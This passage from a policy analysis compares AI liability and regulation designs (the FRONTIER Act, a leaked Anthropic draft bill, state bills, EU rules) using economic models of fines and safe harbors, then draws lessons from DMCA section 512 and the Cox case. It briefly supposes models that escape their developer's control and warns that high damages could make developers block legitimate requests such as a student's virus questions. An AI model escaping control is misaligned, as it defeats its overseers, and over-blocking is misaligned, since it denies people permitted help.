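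This gives the EU's penalty regime a weak form of safe harbor. The code does not create the formal presumption of compliance that comes with official standards, and the Commission can still fine a signatory that breaks the act. Signing also does not protect a company from lawsuits by people its models injure. Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers immunity from liability for catastrophes in return for much the same commitment.

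SB 315 also contains a small safe harbor. If Illinois officials designate a federal rule as equivalent, a developer can choose to follow that rule, and to the extent it does, Illinois will treat it as complying with the state act. The federal rule must require independent audits, and breaking it would count as breaking the state act. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports.

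### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this state regulation with federal duties and daily fines. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Lawmakers introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law by late October, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

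The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

- *Frontier developers* have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. There is no minimum revenue.
- *Large frontier developers* also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year.
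- *Very large frontier developers* have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must retain a licensed independent verifier, which assesses them continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would partly solve the problem of developer B. In the top tier, the verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had kept its commitments.

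However, the bill sets a loose standard for a developer's precautions, which suffice if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several major diseases could use that test to justify a great deal of danger.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

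Ordinary breaches carry a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in can enforce it. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyzed a June discussion draft with the same $1 million daily maximum. It suggested that this maximum might be more lenient than the state laws, which don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could be true if a state court counted many violations on the same day. But for a failure that lasts months, the federal fine looks much harsher, because a state court might treat the whole period as one violation.

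The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. It also says laws of general application would remain in force, so victims could probably still sue for negligence. Workers might have less protection, however, because the summary of the July bill doesn't list the June draft's ban on retaliation against employees who report violations.

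### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators and override the state frontier laws, but it would give the government much less power.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that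 the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The two bills differ most in whether the government can stop a model before a court rules. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court first, which might take too long if a model had already escaped its developer's control.

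The evaluators would also be weaker, because they could certify themselves without a license or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The Commerce Department could not fix this later by writing its own standards, and the draft would override state laws on the subject, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

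One reasonable argument for making the government go to court is that officials could use an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has some cause to worry about this. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the FRONTIER Act already has short time limits, a hearing and judicial review, and the fear of political abuse is not a reason to let evaluators license themselves.

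Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that carry out AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The fines compared with developers' revenue

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $400 billion. The table shows each maximum fine as a share of a year's revenue, assuming the Commission would count the revenue of Alphabet's whole group.

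| Maximum fine | Developer with $500 million | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.008% | 0.0003% |
| A repeat violation in New York or Illinois ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.0008% |
| One violation of the FRONTIER Act lasting a year ($365 million) | 73% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| EU AI Act | 3% or slightly more | 3% | 3% |

California's maximum fine for skipping a safety test is $1 million, about what OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. Delaying a major release by even a day to run the test could easily cost more. Bad publicity might still make a violation expensive, but the fine itself would be a minor business cost.

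The EU's maximum fine would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $12 billion for Alphabet, though the Commission could impose far less. A percentage has a clear advantage over a fixed sum here because it grows with the company. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could ruin a small developer within a year while costing Alphabet less than a thousandth of its revenue.

The $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order is more serious. A company that just meets the spending threshold for the bill's top tier spends about $9 million a day on AI development, so the fine would roughly double its daily spending. For a company that spends ten times as much, the fine would add only about a tenth to daily spending, and the threat of criminal prosecution would probably matter more to its executives.

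## How does each design change what it pays a firm to do?

Whether a company would profit from breaking a rule despite the fine depends on how much it saves by breaking the rule and how likely the state is to catch it. Comparing the fine with the company's revenue shows only whether the company could afford it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else.

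Suppose a developer saves an amount *s* by skipping a safety duty, and the state catches it with probability *p* and imposes a fine *f*. The developer ends up with *s* − *f* if the state catches it and *s* if not, which averages out at *s* − *pf*. If it complies, it saves nothing and pays nothing. So a developer that cares only about the average will comply if

*p* × *f* > *s*

A legislature can therefore deter violations equally well with a small fine that most violators pay or a huge one that few pay. Detection requires inspectors and courts, while raising a fine costs the state very little, so Becker found that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to catch very few and fine those few enormously. This doesn't work when the necessary fine exceeds what the offender owns, which is a serious problem for AI.

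### Real precautions or paper compliance

The rest of this section uses an invented developer as its example. Its model could cause an accident that does $6 billion of damage. Real precautions cost $40 million a year and hold the chance of the accident to 1 in 300 each year. Paper compliance costs $4 million a year and leaves the yearly chance at 1 in 100.

In Case A, the developer can pay for the whole accident, and the courts make it do so however careful it was. Its expected lawsuit costs are $60 million a year under paper compliance and $20 million under real precautions. Adding the cost of carrying out each option brings the totals to $64 million and $60 million, so liability alone makes real precautions cheaper, but by only $4 million a year.

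If a legislature instead grants immunity to any developer that publishes the right documents, both options protect the developer from lawsuits, because both include the documents. The developer then has only the $4 million and $40 million costs to compare, so it switches to the $4 million option. Illinois's SB 3444 is fairly close to this design, since developers write their own protocols.

A better shield would protect only developers that took real precautions. If victims' lawyers discover that a developer did only the paperwork, it loses the shield and pays in full. With a detection rate of *d*, doing only the paperwork costs $4 million plus *d* times $60 million, which exceeds $40 million only if *d* is above 60%.

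A 60% detection rate may be more achievable than it sounds, because lawyers only have to identify developers that don't qualify for the safe harbor after an accident, when the developer is under scrutiny. Requiring the developer to prove that it qualifies would raise the rate further. But 60% could be unachievable after a slow or confusing accident.

### When liability is too weak

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell names four things that matter when a society chooses between lawsuits and safety rules: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits have an advantage on the last point because they cost nothing until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to check firms that would never have had an accident.

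Lawsuits are a poor deterrent when the harm a firm could cause exceeds its assets, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the problem can also lead firms to take up activities they should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

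Lawsuits also fail when victims can't trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears only years later, or when it is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. All three can happen with AI. If a model helped criminals steal a little from each of a million people, few of the victims would hire a lawyer.

Case B is the same accident with weaker liability, perhaps because the developer owns only $3 billion or because half the damage never leads to a successful claim. Expected lawsuit costs fall by half, to $30 million under paper compliance and $10 million under real precautions. In total, paper compliance now costs the developer $34 million and real precautions cost $50 million. Real precautions would still be better for society, since the accident is as likely and as damaging as before, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to take them.

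A safe harbor can't make real precautions less expensive than paperwork alone, whatever the detection rate. Even if lawyers caught every developer that did only the paperwork, that approach would cost a developer at most $34 million, while real precautions with full immunity would cost $40 million.

A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a firm being unable to pay them in full. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident, as a model for encouraging AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The paper acknowledges that the cap doesn't reduce the danger. A $3 billion cap would turn Case A into Case B, so anyone who copied the idea would need another way to make developers careful.

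Compulsory insurance might do the reverse. If the developer in Case B had to insure against the full $6 billion, and the insurer could check its precautions, a fair premium would be $60 million for paper compliance and $20 million for real precautions, as in Case A. The developer probably wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily, because half the premium would cover damage it could never pay for anyway.

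But if the insurer can't tell the two apart, it has to charge the same premium for both, and the developer saves $36 million by doing only the paperwork. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Compulsory insurance can also keep firms with few assets out of an activity, including some that should be in it.

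### What a fine adds

A fine comes on top of the lawsuits. In Case B, the developer saves $36 million on precautions by doing only the paperwork but expects to pay $20 million more in lawsuits, so its net saving, the *s* in Becker's condition, is $16 million. A single $1 million fine can't outweigh that, even if the state catches every violation.

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for ordinary breaches is $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The expected fine exceeds the saving once the chance of detection is above about 4.4%, or roughly one year in 23. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost under each rule, in millions of dollars, where *d* is the chance of detection.

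| Rule | Case A: paper compliance | Case A: real precautions | Case B: paper compliance | Case B: real precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 64 | 60 | 34 | 50 |
| Shield for documents alone | 4 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Shield lost on detection | 4 + 60*d* | 40 | 4 + 30*d* | 40 |
| Liability plus one $1 million fine | 64 + *d* | 60 | 34 + *d* | 50 |
| Liability plus $1 million a day for a year | 64 + 365*d* | 60 | 34 + 365*d* | 50 |

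The detection rates for the shield and the fine aren't quite comparable. Lawyers have to expose the paperwork after an accident, with victims, a court and heavy publicity to help them, while a regulator has to find it in a year when nothing has gone wrong, unless the developer reports itself. Even so, 4.4% is a low detection rate to require.

Combining the daily fine with the shield would make the fine less effective in Case B. If the same detection rate applied to both, it would have to exceed about 9% for the combination to work, because a developer that did only the paperwork and escaped detection would avoid lawsuits as well as the fine.

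### When the regulator knows too little

All of this assumes that the regulator knows which precautions are real. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation goes wrong because each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range across all firms and has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms have to spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous firms can spend too little.

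Shavell illustrates this with firms whose accidents would each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard is to make every firm spend $86.12 on care. Whether lawsuits would do better depends on how much they have been weakened:

- If each firm has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, lawsuits alone beat the standard. Using both is better still, and the regulator can then lower the standard to $70. Only the safest firms, those whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, need the standard at all, because the others spend more than $70 for fear of being sued.
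- If each firm has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard alone beats lawsuits. Adding lawsuits doesn't help, because no firm fears them enough to spend more than $86.12.

Kierans and colleagues argue that harm from advanced AI could exceed any company's ability to pay, which is a reason to regulate. They also describe developers as so opaque that outsiders can't readily check their safety claims, which makes it hard to regulate well. For catastrophes, the inability to pay seems to be the worse problem, because a court can't collect $200 billion from a company that doesn't have it, while audits and disclosure can teach a regulator more about a developer.

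The regulator may also know things that developers don't. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that regulation does better when firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. Government weapons scientists, for instance, may know better than an AI company which answers would really help someone build a biological weapon.

Shavell observes that most risky activities face both regulation and lawsuits, and that obeying a regulation generally doesn't make a firm immune. A compliance shield would grant that immunity. In the first of Shavell's two situations, if firms became immune by spending $70, the dangerous ones would cut their spending to that amount. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to $86.12, and the most dangerous firms would still spend too little.

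### How the results change under other assumptions

The worked example assumes that the developer has only two options, knows exactly what each will cost, and ignores its reputation and legal fees. It also assumes that the regulator never punishes a careful developer by mistake. If the regulator sometimes did, the 4.4% would have to be the difference between the chance of fining a careless developer and the chance of fining a careful one. Fining developers at random would give them no reason to be careful, however large the fines.

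The developer also cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse developer would pay extra to avoid a large loss, so the same fine would deter it at a lower detection rate. According to the entry *law, public enforcement of* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), a government can keep risk-averse people equally deterred by raising the fine and catching fewer of them, even though the average amount they pay falls.

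The effect is small here, though. Suppose the developer in Case B has $3 billion and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion. If its lawsuits are a steady yearly cost, the necessary detection rate falls only from 4.4% to 4.1%, because $365 million is only about 12% of its wealth.

Some developers may like risk. Becker shows that raising the chance of detection deters such people more than raising the fine by the same proportion. If a company's founders are betting everything on one model, doubling the number of inspectors may deter them more than doubling the penalty.

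Bankruptcy weakens fines as well as lawsuits. A startup with only $100 million that could cause the same accident would expect to pay about $1 million a year in lawsuits under paper compliance and a third of that under real precautions, so lawsuits give it little reason to take real precautions. It could pay only $100 million of the $365 million fine, so the chance of detection has to exceed about 35% before real precautions cost it less than paper compliance.

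Shavell avoids this difficulty by assuming that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. That makes the standard more like a license than a duty backed by a fine. A license works as well on a poor firm as on a rich one, if the state can enforce it.

A race to release a model first changes the results most. Kierans and colleagues say that competition already pushes AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Suppose proper testing would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million in profits. In Case A, real precautions would then cost it $160 million and paper compliance $64 million, so liability alone would fail to make real precautions the cheaper choice. It would fail whenever the delay cost more than $4 million.

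The daily fine is a stronger deterrent, but still not strong enough. With a $100 million delay in Case B, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 32% for the fine to deter a violation. If the delay cost more than $349 million, about what OpenAI took in every ten days in 2025, no detection rate would be high enough, and the developer would do better to release the model and pay the fine every day for a year. An order to withdraw the model has a big advantage because it takes away the lead that the developer broke the rule to get.

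### Why developers stop at the threshold

Suppose the developer in Case A could spend $50 million a year on precautions instead of $40 million, cutting the chance of the accident to 1 in 1,200 and expected lawsuits from $20 million to $5 million. Under liability alone, it would spend the extra $10 million because its total cost would fall from $60 million to $55 million. But if a shield protects any developer that takes the $40 million precautions, the extra spending saves it nothing. It would therefore spend only $40 million, even though another $10 million would prevent $15 million of expected damage.

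A mandate for the $40 million precautions wouldn't have this effect if victims could still sue, as they can under SB 53. The fine would give the developer a reason to take the required precautions, and the risk of lawsuits would give it a reason to do more.

Ordinary negligence law also has a threshold. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a firm that takes exactly the care a court requires owes nothing, so further care would only cost it money. In practice, a firm can't be sure how much care a court will require or whether the court will correctly assess what the firm did. Shavell shows that modest uncertainty of this kind leads firms to take more care than the standard requires. Lawyers like safe harbors because they remove this uncertainty, but they also remove the extra care it produces.

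A sharp threshold still has an advantage. A developer that reaches it escapes all liability, which is a much bigger reward than just reducing the chance of an accident. Shavell's 1986 paper finds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability for this reason. In the worked example, strict liability induces real precautions only if the developer has more than $5.4 billion. If real precautions brought complete immunity, and courts could always recognize them, $3.6 billion would be enough. A demanding shield could therefore improve the behavior of developers with between $3.6 billion and $5.4 billion. It wouldn't change the behavior of poorer developers, or of richer ones, which would take real precautions anyway.

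### When a compliance defense makes sense

The best economic argument for a shield has more to do with keeping useful companies in business than with making them careful. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes and that some activities are worth more to society than to the firms that carry them out. A company that invents a drug, for example, may earn much less than the drug is worth to patients.

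In one model, some firms are already safe and gain nothing from extra precautions, while others are unsafe and need them. After an accident, a court can see whether a firm took the precautions but may be wrong about whether it needed to. A safe firm that skipped them could therefore lose a lawsuit, and that risk may keep it from starting up. A regulator can help by examining firms in advance and limiting the liability of those it judges safe and those that take the precautions it orders.

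Whether the firm should then be completely immune depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. If an unsafe firm that skipped its precautions would still do society more good than harm, Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that a firm that complies should face no liability. Otherwise, they conclude that victims should still be able to sue, but for smaller damages. They think complete immunity might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or airplanes.

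A frontier model that could help kill thousands of people looks more like the second kind, since its benefits would have to be enormous to justify releasing it without precautions. The theory also assumes that a firm can pay for the harm it does, so it leaves out the main reason to expect AI developers to take too little care. The immunity also depends on an examination in advance, which Dean Ball's proposal includes but SB 3444 doesn't.

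The argument is stronger for the everyday errors that the RISE Act covers. A diagnostic model that occasionally misreads a scan may still save many more patients than it harms, and fear of lawsuits could keep it off the market. But that bill doesn't require an examination either, so a developer with a bad model and good documentation would get the same protection as one with a good model.

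## What did the copyright safe harbor do to the behavior of online services?

In section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress exempted American internet companies from damages for their users' copyright infringement if they helped copyright owners fight it. Companies responded in three main ways. Many removed whatever copyright owners complained about, some built private systems that did much more than the law required, and the internet provider Cox did so little that it lost its protection.

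### How section 512 works

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code covers four activities: carrying users' data, as an internet access provider does; making temporary copies to speed up delivery; hosting what users upload; and linking to material, as a search engine does. A company that qualifies isn't liable for damages, though a court can still order it to block particular material or subscribers.

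Suppose a musician finds one of their songs in a video that somebody uploaded without permission.

1. The musician sends the video site a notice that identifies the song and the video and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The penalty for perjury applies only to the sender's claim to represent the copyright owner, and not to the claim of infringement.
2. The site has to remove the video "expeditiously" and promptly tell the uploader.
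3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which declares under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. They also have to accept that the musician can sue them in federal court.
4. The site forwards the counter-notice to the musician and restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the musician sues first.

These steps don't apply to an access provider, because it has nothing to take down. But every company that wants protection must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". Congress didn't define "repeat infringer" or say which circumstances are appropriate.

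Hosts and search engines also lose protection if they fail to act quickly once they know that material is infringing, or once they know facts that make the infringement apparent (called "red flag" knowledge). Courts have read both conditions narrowly. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court decided that both require knowledge of specific infringing clips, not just a general awareness of piracy on the site. The court added that a site can't deliberately avoid finding out.

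Section 512 doesn't require companies to monitor their services. Together with the knowledge tests, this gives them a reason not to look for infringement, because a company that searches its own site may learn things that oblige it to act.

The protection is valuable because copyright damages can be enormous. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A site that willfully infringed the copyright in 1,000 songs could owe up to $150 million, even if the songs would have earned only a few thousand dollars.

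### Removal on demand

The most detailed evidence on how companies responded comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). The researchers surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and interviewed six major senders of notices, promising confidentiality. They also had law students check by hand a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests that companies had given to a public archive over six months. Google helped fund the work with a gift but didn't direct it or review the results before publication.

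Most of the 29 services received few notices and had people review them. Some public reports show that this review can be quite strict. In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 takedown requests it received.

Other services received so many notices that they had to process most of them with software. Google received 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008, but it processed 345 million in 2014. Large copyright owners had started using software to find suspected infringement and send notices automatically.

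Most services told the researchers that they removed material when they were unsure whether it infringed copyright. Four said they removed everything they received a request about. One service with a review board for difficult cases described each refusal as "betting the company".

The sample of notices suggests that when services remove material on demand, they remove a lot that they shouldn't. All the requests in the main sample appeared to be automated, and they went to Google's web search.

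- In 4.2% of requests, the material plainly didn't match the work that the sender said it infringed. That would be about 4.5 million requests over the six months, with a margin of error running from 2 million to 7 million.
- Another 28.4% had other features that raised doubts about their validity.
- More than 15% of requests raised doubts about whether they had properly identified the work or the infringing material, and 7.3% raised a possible defense of fair use, the rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

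A separate sample of requests to Google's image search had an even higher share in doubt, 70.2%. One person had sent more than half of the requests in that sample, and none of them were really about copyright. Without that person's requests, the share in doubt was 36.8%.

These figures show that senders weren't checking their requests very carefully, and section 512 gave them little reason to. The figures don't show how much lawful material was removed, because a doubtful request can still be correct and Google could have refused some of the bad ones. Over two-thirds of the web search requests concerned sites for finding or sharing files, where a lot of the material probably did infringe.

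### Why false notices cost so little

The table shows what a host risks when it receives a valid notice about a user's upload.

| | The upload infringes | The upload is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Host removes it | Owes nothing | Owes nothing if it acted in good faith and followed the counter-notice steps |
| Host leaves it up | Loses protection and may owe up to $150,000 per work | Owes no damages, but may have to win a lawsuit to prove it |

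Suppose a host thinks there is a 95% chance that a home video is lawful. If the copyright owner would sue, and a court would award $30,000 for infringement, leaving the video up costs the host an expected $1,500 plus legal fees. Advertising on the video might earn the host a few cents, so the host removes it.

Congress tried to protect uploaders with section 512(f), which makes people liable for the harm they cause by knowingly misrepresenting that material is infringing. But the section doesn't cover someone who sends a mistaken takedown notice out of carelessness, and an uploader can recover only provable losses, which for a home video are usually close to zero. A copyright owner, by contrast, can collect statutory damages without proving a loss.

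*Lenz v. Universal* shows how little section 512(f) requires of copyright owners. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music after it had YouTube remove her short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. But the court asked only whether the sender sincerely believed the use was unauthorized, not whether that belief was reasonable, so a sender who considers fair use briefly and gets it wrong is not liable.

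Counter-notices haven't made up for this. Urban and colleagues interviewed companies and notice senders, and only one reported seeing more than a handful of counter-notices a year. An uploader who sends one risks a federal lawsuit over a video that may be worth nothing to them. The researchers recommended making notice senders swear to the truth of the whole notice, lowering the standard of proof for victims of false notices, and raising the penalty for sending them.

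### Private systems beyond the law

A third group of services did more than section 512 required. The best-known example is YouTube, with its Content ID system. Copyright owners give YouTube copies of their works, and software compares new uploads with those copies. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video, or leave it up and collect advertising revenue from it. Other services let trusted copyright owners delete material directly, or used software to stop users from uploading removed files again.

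Section 512 only partly explains why services adopted these systems. Urban and colleagues suggest that services tended to adopt them because they were struggling to handle huge numbers of notices, and some also signed private agreements with copyright owners. Content ID also lets YouTube and copyright owners make money from videos they would otherwise have to fight over.

However, section 512 didn't punish companies for doing more than it required. The video site Veoh had software that could recognize copies of files, and Universal argued that Veoh should have used it to block every new upload of material it had already removed. The court disagreed, because section 512 doesn't make protection depend on monitoring. If Universal had won, other companies would have had a good reason not to build such software.

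Smaller services still worried that these voluntary systems would become the norm. Several told the researchers that they couldn't afford filters and feared that courts or copyright owners would eventually expect them. A voluntary standard set by the largest companies could then keep new competitors out.

### The Copyright Office's review

In May 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office finished the first government study of whether notice and takedown worked, after holding public meetings and receiving more than 92,000 written submissions. Its *Section 512 Study* concludes that the system is unbalanced and suggests adjusting several rules, including those on repeat infringers and on services' knowledge of infringement, but not replacing the whole system.

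Services had praised section 512 for letting them grow without ruinous lawsuits, according to a summary by the Authors Alliance (2020). Copyright owners complained that material reappeared as soon as they had it removed, and users' groups complained about mistaken removals. After the Copyright Office's report came out, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, said that services "must do more to hold up their end of the bargain". The Re:Create Coalition said the office had mostly ignored the arguments of technology platforms, libraries and consumer groups, according to Next TV's *Copyright Office*. But it was pleased that the office hadn't recommended requiring services to stop removed material from reappearing.

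Almost all copyright owners were dissatisfied with the law, while online services were not. The Copyright Office took this disagreement as evidence that the law was missing some of its aims, as Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System* explains. This evidence is weak because copyright owners would gain from stricter rules whether or not the present ones work, so they would probably complain in either case.

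Neither the review nor the 2016 study can show how much infringement there would have been without section 512. Notice and takedown is clearly faster and cheaper than suing, and both sides told Urban and colleagues that they relied on it. But copyright owners kept finding the same material again, because the safe harbor mostly rewarded companies for removing particular copies rather than preventing infringement.

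### Cox's thirteen strikes

Cox Communications sells internet access, so its main obligation under section 512 was to have a real policy on repeat infringers. Its 13-strike policy began with polite warnings and ended with closing the account. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music. In that time, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

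Cox clearly complied only on paper. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Cox hadn't reasonably implemented its policy for terminating repeat infringers, so the safe harbor didn't protect it. Sony and other music companies sued that year, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The jury had seen evidence that Cox kept serving known infringers because it didn't want to lose the revenue.

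Cox appealed. The appeals court rejected one of the two grounds for liability and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the other ground, contributory infringement, which makes a company responsible for helping others infringe. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox on that ground.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve particular subscribers while knowing that they infringe isn't enough. Cox therefore avoided contributory liability even though it had lost its safe harbor.

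Sony had argued that section 512 would be pointless if access providers weren't liable in the first place. The majority answered that section 512 only creates defenses, and that failing to qualify for one doesn't make a company liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but warned that the majority's narrow rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

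Sotomayor's warning follows from simple arithmetic. Imagine an access provider that would lose $6 million a year by closing repeat infringers' accounts. If keeping them open carries a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion verdict, the expected loss is $20 million a year, so the provider closes them. If the new ruling cuts that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million, and the provider saves $5 million a year by keeping the accounts open. The ruling removed most of the reason to comply with section 512, even though Congress didn't change the statute.

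The effect should be smaller for companies that host material. Ochoa expects them to keep following notice and takedown, because they can still face other kinds of copyright liability that don't depend on intent. If access providers stop complying, the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could change their incentives or make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory.

### Lessons for AI safety

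The Cox ruling shows a serious weakness in any safe harbor for AI developers, who have little reason to meet its conditions if courts wouldn't hold them liable anyway. Courts have hardly begun to decide when developers are liable for what other people do with their models. Suppose a state adopted Dean Ball's proposal for immunity in return for yearly audits, and its courts then ruled that developers weren't responsible for criminals' misuse. The immunity would add very little protection, and developers could drop the audits, but they would still have to comply with a mandate such as California's SB 53.

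Statutory damages for copyright infringement gave companies a strong reason to seek the safe harbor's protection, even though most individual infringements did little provable harm. Legislators could give AI developers a similar reason by setting minimum damages for harms that are hard to measure. But statutory damages also led hosts to remove lawful videos, so high damages for AI harms might lead developers to block many legitimate requests, such as a biology student's questions about viruses.

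The wording of the conditions matters too. Cox lost its protection because section 512 requires companies to implement their policies reasonably. Under a rule like Illinois's SB 3444, Cox might have kept its protection by publishing a policy that promised almost nothing and then following it.

Legislators should be especially careful about copying the safe harbor's knowledge conditions. A host can wait for copyright owners to find infringement instead of looking for it. If an AI developer kept its immunity as long as it didn't know about a dangerous capability, it would have a reason to test less. Making immunity conditional on specific tests avoids this problem.

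The biggest difference is that a copyright owner can usually point to a particular file and ask a company to remove it, whereas there may be nobody outside an AI company who knows that anything is wrong before its model causes harm. The courts could also compare the record companies' 163,000 notices with the 32 accounts Cox closed. If a developer ran a careless test for biological weapons risk on an unreleased model, outsiders would have no similar record.

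Notices could still help with some kinds of misuse. If a bank traced fraudulent messages to an account on a developer's servers, it could report the account and the developer could close it. Legislators would need stronger penalties for false reports than section 512(f) provides, or competitors and pranksters could get innocent users banned. Notices wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has no account to close.

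Even a prompt response to a notice may come too late. If a pirated song stays online for another two days, its owner loses a little money, but closing an account won't undo the help a model has already given someone in making a dangerous virus. Someone with access to the model and the developer's records therefore has to look for the danger before release.

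## What did Section 230 do, and how did platforms behave where they were fined instead?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks most lawsuits against online services over what their users post, even if the service ignores every complaint. This protection is broader than the copyright safe harbor Congress created two years later, and it has almost no conditions. Germany, and later the EU, instead fined platforms that handled unlawful posts badly. Many of the same companies operated under both systems, so the two can be roughly compared.

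### Why Congress protected moderation

Under American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is as liable as the original writer for a libel it repeats. A distributor such as a newsstand is liable only if it knew about the libel or had reason to know. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor because it had no editorial control over a forum it carried.

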